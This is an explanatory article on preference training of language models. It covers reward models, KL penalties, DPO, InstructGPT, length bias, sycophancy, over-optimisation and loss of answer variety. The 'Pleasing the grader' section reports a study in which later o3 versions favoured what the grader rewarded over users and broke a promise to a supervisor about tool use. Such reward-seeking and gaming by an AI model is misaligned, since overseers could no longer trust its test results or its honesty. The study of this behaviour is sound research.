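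loss = −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The reward model is trained with log loss, as in pretraining, but it predicts which answer a rater chose instead of the next token. The loss is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The reward model can therefore use what the language model learned about careful and careless text during pretraining.

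### What the scores do to the model

RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to it. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the sum of p(y) · ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] over all answers. This second term is the **KL penalty**, and the number β sets its strength. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty has two purposes. It discourages the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model has seen, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

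The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its old one times exp(reward/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, a model trained on hurried forum replies gave "definately" a probability of 10% and "definitely" 90%. Suppose the misspelling has a reward of −1, the correct spelling has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The misspelling's weight becomes 0.10 · exp(−2) = 0.0135, while the correct spelling's weight stays at 0.90. After rescaling, the probability of "definately" is 0.0135/0.9135, or about 1.5%. The next table compares this result with two alternatives.

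| Probability of "definately" | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | −0.100 | 0.000 | −0.100 |
| 1.5% | −0.015 | 0.030 | −0.045 |
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.053 | −0.053 |

Removing the misspelling completely would raise the reward a little but raise the penalty by more. The best probability for the misspelling is 3.9% with β = 1 and about one in 200,000 with β = 0.1.

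The proof that p* is the best possible model takes one step. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, so the total is highest when the last KL divergence is zero, which happens when p equals p*. In the example, β · ln Z is −0.045, the same as the best total in the table.

Unlike a change of decoding method, the formula can correct an error that most writers make. Suppose that 60% of writers misspell "definitely" as "definately". Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of the misspelling to 69%, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. A penalty of one point with β = 0.5 would lower the probability from 60% to 17%, and greedy decoding would then pick the correct spelling.

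But the formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. With β = 0.5, an answer that starts at one in a million must score 6.9 points higher than one that starts near certainty to become equally likely. Preference training therefore depends on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning to make good answers reasonably likely.

The formula also describes an ideal that real training does not reach. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used β = 0.05. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds of the better answer by 485 million if it scored one point higher, but training ended long before the odds shifted that far.

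### Training without a reward model

DPO starts from the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln[p*(y)/p₀(y)] + β · ln Z

Computing Z would require adding up every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical. But Z is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

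loss = −ln σ( β · ln[p(better)/p₀(better)] − β · ln[p(worse)/p₀(worse)] )

The spelling example confirms that the two methods agree. The probability of "definitely" rose from 0.90 to 0.985, and that of "definately" fell from 0.10 to 0.0148. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 · (0.09 + 1.91) = 1, which equals the original difference in reward.

DPO weights each update by how wrong the model's current ranking is. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the better answer leads by one point, and 0.73 if it trails by one point. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

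If raters split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest when the difference inside σ is zero, so the model keeps the preference it started with. This fits the experiments on political opinions, in which DPO on a balanced set left models close to where they had started. If every rater chooses the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the other answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β, so only the amount of training limits the change.

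*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats this derivation and describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

### Summaries that beat the originals

OpenAI's experiment with forum summaries established the method for language models. In an earlier attempt by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers rated the summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team therefore gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

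The data came from about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added "TL;DR" summaries. The team removed duplicates, unsuitable topics and some profane summaries, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. Models with up to 13 billion parameters first learned to imitate these summaries.

Labelers then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries from several sources, including the Reddit users, the supervised models and earlier versions of the feedback models. On one subset, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even low-confidence judgments improved the reward model. The team then trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to score well on the reward model, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal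 policy optimization (PPO).

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, versus 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries, 45% earned a perfect overall score of 7, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size. The feedback models did better on accuracy, coverage and coherence, and improved most on coverage.

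In one example, a man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He says he had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on dates. His own summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, which could mislead a reader. The supervised model leaves out that it is his first date. The feedback model includes the first date, the cycling, his nerves and his request for tips.

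The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the source of the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. The larger feedback model's preference rate fell from about 70% to about 65%, so length explained only about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

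One reason for the improvement is that the reward model could detect errors that matter. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It also scored summaries higher after labelers made small improvements 83% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred the improved versions (84%). The supervised model's log-probability was a much weaker guide. When labelers compared two summaries by the larger feedback model, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability no more than half the time, while the reward model's scores matched their choices 62% of the time.

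### From forum posts to news

The team also tested the models on CNN/DailyMail news articles, although the feedback models had trained only on Reddit posts. Labelers scored the overall quality of each summary from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
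| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Training a model to imitate Reddit summaries did little to improve its news summaries. At this model size, it worked no better than showing the pretrained model a few good news summaries. The feedback model nearly matched a model trained on news summaries, even though the feedback model's summaries were little more than half as long. What it learned from the comparisons apparently applied beyond Reddit.

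The labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. Length explains much of this preference, but the three sentences would still score an estimated 5.68 if the lengths were equal. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers scored the opening sentences at least three points higher, and the researchers checked these cases. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10, it added information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these references perfectly would therefore write worse summaries than a program that copies the first three sentences.

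However, T5 was trained only to imitate the reference summaries and still scored higher than them, so a model doesn't always need preference training to outscore its training text. T5 copied much more from the articles than the references did, and its decoding method searched for highly probable summaries, which may have filtered out some of the references' scattered faults.

The Reddit experiment shows that learning from trained labelers' comparisons beats imitating Reddit users, but not that it beats imitating summaries written by the labelers themselves. The labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the team did not have the resources to have them spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate.

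### General requests: InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, came closer to that test. They used the same method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answers requests of all kinds. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000. For each ranked prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, and ranking nine answers provides 36 comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without human answers.

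Raters liked GPT-3's outputs least, those of GPT-3 with examples in its prompt more, the supervised model's more still and InstructGPT's most. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time and to GPT-3 without examples 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. However, the comparisons had an advantage over the demonstrations because they covered more prompts.

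Preference training for the largest InstructGPT also took only about 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of one small group. But two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

The results were mixed on the faults that a model can pick up from its training text.

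| Fault | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Adding facts when the answer should use only the given text | 21% of answers instead of 41% |
| False answers on TruthfulQA | Fewer, except in the smallest model |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text after a request for it | Much more |
| Stereotyped preferences between paired sentences | About the same |

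The size of the gain on TruthfulQA is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while in their results they call the improvement small but significant.

The formula for the best model may explain why some faults remained. If two answers get the same reward, their relative probability stays as it was in the starting model, so preference training can correct only faults that the reward model penalises. Most of the prompts were ordinary tasks such as writing and brainstorming, where few answers were openly hateful, and the contractors who produced the training data were told to put helpfulness first, even if a user asked for something harmful. OLMo 2's stereotype scores likewise barely changed during DPO.

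InstructGPT could also accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe eating socks helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts included too few questions with false premises.

Preference training also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension, on choosing sensible endings for short passages and on translation from French. To limit these declines, the team mixed ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced all the declines and eliminated some, without making raters like the answers less. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the reading scores.

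### Why imitating the preferred answers is not enough

A simpler method is to throw away the worse answer in each pair and fine-tune the model on the better one. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with the Reddit comparisons, starting from a supervised version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The result was not significantly better than the supervised model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. All three methods used the same comparisons, so these results give more direct evidence than the earlier experiments did that learning from the worse answers matters.

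Preference training may improve on supervised fine-tuning by less than GPT-4's judgments suggest. People chose the supervised model's summaries over PPO's best ones 43% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 27% or 32% of the time, depending on its instructions.

Imitating winners works well only when good answers are already common. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are excellent, and that raters always prefer an excellent answer to an ordinary one. If each pair contains two independent answers, the winner is excellent with a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so a perfect imitator of the winners would still write ordinary answers about 98% of the time. If half the answers are excellent to begin with, the same method raises the share to 75%.

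*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied two ways to improve a model's outputs. **On-policy sampling** means training on answers the current model has just written. A **negative gradient** is an update that lowers the probability of a bad answer. The main preference-training methods differ in which of these they use.

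| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred answers in a fixed dataset | No | No |
| Repeatedly sampling answers and imitating the best | Yes | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on pairs of the model's own new answers | Yes | Yes |

The researchers rewarded models for the length of their answers, which let them control how often the starting model already wrote the best ones. The results matched the calculation's prediction. In one task, shorter was always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best answers. DPO did much better than imitating the preferred answers, and frequent fresh samples helped PPO improve faster. In another task, the best length was the dataset average, 203. The starting model already wrote many such answers, and all the methods did about equally well.

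DPO on the model's own new answers did best when good answers were rare. In this method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers. On two more realistic datasets of general requests, DPO also improved on the starting model much more than imitation did. However, those answers were scored by other reward models, and the language models had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the size of the advantage for people using current systems is uncertain.

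On-policy sampling helps even without new human comparisons, because the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. Suppose that raters prefer concise answers and that the shortest one in the dataset has 50 words. A model that only imitates the dataset has no example of a shorter answer. With on-policy sampling, the model sometimes writes a 45-word answer, and the reward model scores it higher. Training then makes such answers more common, which makes a 40-word answer more likely next time. The model also gets feedback on its own mistakes, which imitation does not provide.

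Tajwar and colleagues connect both techniques to the direction of the KL divergence. Next-token prediction weights the divergence by how common each text is in the corpus, which is why the bell curve in the earlier example stretched over both clusters of data. On-policy methods weight it by how often the model itself writes each answer, so the model can concentrate on one group of good answers and ignore the rest, which makes its output less varied.

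Training a model to give worse answers less often can also make better answers less likely. DPO's loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the better answer to 5% and the worse one to 1%. The loss falls even though the better answer has become rarer, and the other 14 percentage points have gone to answers that no rater compared, which may be better or worse. Tajwar and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in the smaller model. In the larger one, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. They attribute the difference partly to the larger model's data, which contained clearer contrasts because it paired answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

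### What recent models do

Olmo 3 combines several of these techniques but relies far less on human judgment than InstructGPT did. Many of its DPO pairs consist of a large model's answer and a much smaller model's, which should provide the clear contrast that Tajwar and colleagues describe. Neither answer comes from the model being trained, so these pairs provide a negative gradient without on-policy sampling.

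In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model trains on its own answers, and the below-average ones become less probable. The model's outputs can still become better than the training text when a program does the scoring, because the program can detect correct answers or working code that are rare in the corpus.

Measurements of individual training stages suggest that the later stages help most with tasks whose answers can be checked. On reasoning problems, reinforcement learning beat even power sampling from the base model, while fluent answers to garbled prompts came largely from supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version is a more direct measure of the quality of whole answers than either result, but InstructGPT dates from 2022, and its supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3's supervised stage used more than 2 million, which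 may leave less for preference training to improve.

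## Which faults do the raters' preferences add?

Preference training makes a model's outputs reflect its pretraining corpus less and its raters' preferences more. If raters tend to choose long answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those features highly and the language model learns to produce them. Raters also tend to prefer typical-sounding text, which makes outputs less varied. The reward model adds further errors because it has to estimate how raters would judge answers they haven't seen.

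### Longer answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that the chosen answers are generally longer than the rejected ones. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so this is not necessarily a fault, but it becomes one when a reward model rewards length itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when an improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

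In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward that depended only on response length. This reproduced most of the improvement of ordinary RLHF over supervised fine-tuning. Either length accounted for most of what RLHF achieved in their settings, or the judges who measured the improvement also preferred longer responses.

Researchers can separate length from quality by adjusting for length statistically, as the summary experiment did, or by rewriting the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and keep the rest as similar as possible. They gave the pairs to four reward models, three commercial models as judges, and human raters. The models chose the longer version 60% of the time and the version with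 a list 90% of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the majority of raters on 39% of pairs. The raters largely shared the reward models' preference for lists, but the two groups disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

A reward model can favor a feature more consistently than the people whose choices it was trained on. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model reproduces that rate by scoring the answer with jargon 0.18 points higher. But if two answers are otherwise equal, that difference ranks the one with jargon first every time, and the language model then learns to use more jargon.

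Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that labelled the exaggerated version as worse. The models' disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one. The researchers then removed the models' internal signal for length and repeated the test.

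| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Same, length signal nulled | Correct answer is verbose | Same, length signal nulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

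DeBERTa did well only when the correct answer was long, and without the length signal it did no better than guessing. The four newer models gave lower scores to correct answers for being wordy, and removing the length signal reduced this penalty.

Language models acting as judges also differ in how they treat length. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to rank five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the longest answer won 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want more detail, and sometimes ask for it, so removing every link between length and score may not be the right goal.

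A more direct remedy is to penalize the model for every token, but this can cause a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without such a penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The model's multiple-choice scores did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

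Lamparth and colleagues explain that a reward model relies on several features that tend to occur together, so when one no longer raises the reward, training exploits the others. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers are not enough to tell whether a remedy has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature. To find out, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure several features of the new outputs. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

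### Agreement with the user

**Sycophancy** is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Suppose a user states a false belief and the supervised model agrees 30% of the time. If answers that agree score half a point higher than answers that correct the user, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. The increase in percentage points is smaller if the supervised model already corrects the error reliably. A 1% rate of agreement would rise to only 2.7%.

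The extra half point has to come from the comparisons. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is glaring. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores correcting answers higher on average. The average reliably predicts the model's behaviour only under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if correcting answers score higher on average.

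Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

The researchers then had a supervised model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect of preference training therefore depends on the mix of prompts. In their test, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised version.

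Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but one incident fits it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed this behavior partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who were rating answers to their own messages.

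The same mathematics provides a remedy, which is to penalize answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of half a point returns the rate of agreement to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping it no more sycophantic than before. They did not train a model with it, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that detects agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the program misses.

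Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and fine-tuned models to find the source of the problem. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's wrong guess, wrong worked examples or a fake earlier answer from the model. The table counts the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but incorrectly with it, choosing the answer the cue pointed to.

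| Model family | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, and a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer chances to switch, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Qwen is the exception, perhaps because its pretraining text included material written by earlier fine-tuned Qwen models.

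For each kind of cue, the team also computed the average difference in the model's internal values between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm. This difference is a direction in the space of internal values, and the team measured how well it distinguished the two kinds of case, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above a random direction. The base models rarely gave in, so the team tested them on the same prompts, sorted by what the fine-tuned version had done. Apart from Qwen, the base models scored only 0.01 to 0.09 above what could be predicted from the question alone.

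Gupta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the direction three- to fivefold. The ratio is rough because the two figures use different baselines. The comparison also covers all of fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the change comes from preference training. When the researchers subtracted the direction while the model answered, they corrected 7% to 20% of the errors, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

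### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model stops being a reliable guide when a language model is optimised too far against it, a problem called **over-optimisation**. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested this with a series of models trained under weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared the models' summaries with those of the Reddit users. A little optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted that they were still getting better, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

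When a 28-year-old man wrote that he wanted to learn gymnastics, the model that had moved furthest from its starting point, to a KL divergence of 250, produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with "pls". Bad spelling can therefore come from the reward as well as from the corpus. The reward model had probably been trained on too little text like this to score it correctly, since the labelers are unlikely to have liked it.

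Human judgments are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to measure the true gain. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the results fit two formulas:

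- choosing the best of n answers: gain = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The team chose the first formula using results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

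Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. For a given distance from the starting model, the true gain was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

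Random error in the reward model explains only part of the curve. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average would then be, on average, only two points better than average. Selecting more strongly for high scores would improve the answers by half as much as it raised the scores, but it would never make them worse. Since the answers did get worse, the reward model's errors can't all be of this kind.

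Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

How far to optimise should depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

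gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With σ = 1 and p = 1, 1,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9, at a KL divergence of 7.6. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4, at a KL divergence of 14.5. Increasing the KL divergence beyond that point risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain.

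In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The curves may have a different shape when people judge the answers, because these experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, used a model's scores as the measure of quality.

### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards what the developers want, because the model behaves the same as one that aims for what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

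They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the program that grades code preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If both copies write code the way their grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers used documents because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise a test.

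Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was uncertain on some tests. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had simply learned the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the trend.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

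| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what the model thought would earn a reward. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version, so it was not simply less honest. The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying official reports. A model like this could do well on any test of honesty that it recognised as one.

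The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the experiment does not show that models learn to please human raters in the same way. It also covers only one training run. But knowing what the grader rewards raises the score whether the grader is a program or a person, so training on human judgments could encourage the same habit.

### Whose preferences count?

Raters often disagree. In the training data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two labelers chose the same summary 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from missed details or unsettled standards, which discussion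 can fix, although discussion can also make people conform.

The researchers trained labelers to agree with them and kept those who did, so high agreement between the two groups mainly shows that the labelers learned the researchers' standard, not that other readers would share it. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, about 85% had a university degree, and none was over 60. The researchers argue that for more contested tasks, the people a model affects should help define good behaviour.

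When raters disagree about values, preference training can turn a narrow majority into near unanimity in the model's answers. If 55% of raters prefer one of two answers, a reward model that matches them scores that answer 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.05, the value in the summary experiment, the formula for the best model shifts an even split between the two answers to 98% against 2%. Real training usually stops well short of that split.

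Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used SFT, DPO and RLHF to train models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, for example individual choice over the interests of the group. The models then favoured that side by default, even on topics left out of training. They also got worse at arguing or choosing answers from the other side's point of view when a prompt explicitly asked for it. In most of the multiple-choice failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Fine-tuning them only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default.

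This training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not measure how much commercial models have lost. Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy. Developers choose what share of answers should express each view, and training then maximises the reward while staying close to those shares. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value while bringing the balance of views on another closer to its target.

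## Why do fine-tuned models give less varied and more confident answers?

**Diversity collapse** is a loss of variety in a model's answers to the same prompt after fine-tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that tells the same coffee joke five times out of five. Fine-tuned models also tend to be overconfident, meaning they give their answers more probability than their accuracy justifies. The two problems are related because training that moves probability from several possible answers to one makes a model repeat itself and seem certain.

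### From a slight preference to a near certainty

Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large" with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and "big" earns a reward 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference means raters would choose "big" only 52.5% of the time. But the best model under a KL penalty with weight β has exp(0.1/β) times the original odds of choosing "big". With β = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the probability of "big" rises from 60% to 92%. The table gives the probability of "big" for other rewards and penalties.

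| β | "Big" scores 0.1 higher | Equal scores | "Large" scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 60% | 0.007% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that the training objective itself leads to collapse, even with perfect optimisation. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 points higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally probable.

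In maths and code, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. A correct method that was rare before fine-tuning therefore stays less likely than a common one, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't change this.

When a model is flexible enough to fit its target, a KL penalty in either direction can lead to one favoured answer or several, depending on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. Tajwar and colleagues, among others, had attributed the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence, which lets a model concentrate on one group of good answers and leave out the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reasoning holds for models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve.

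They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model was already more likely to write, but others settled on 2. The formula can't fully explain these results, because under it equal rewards leave the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged.

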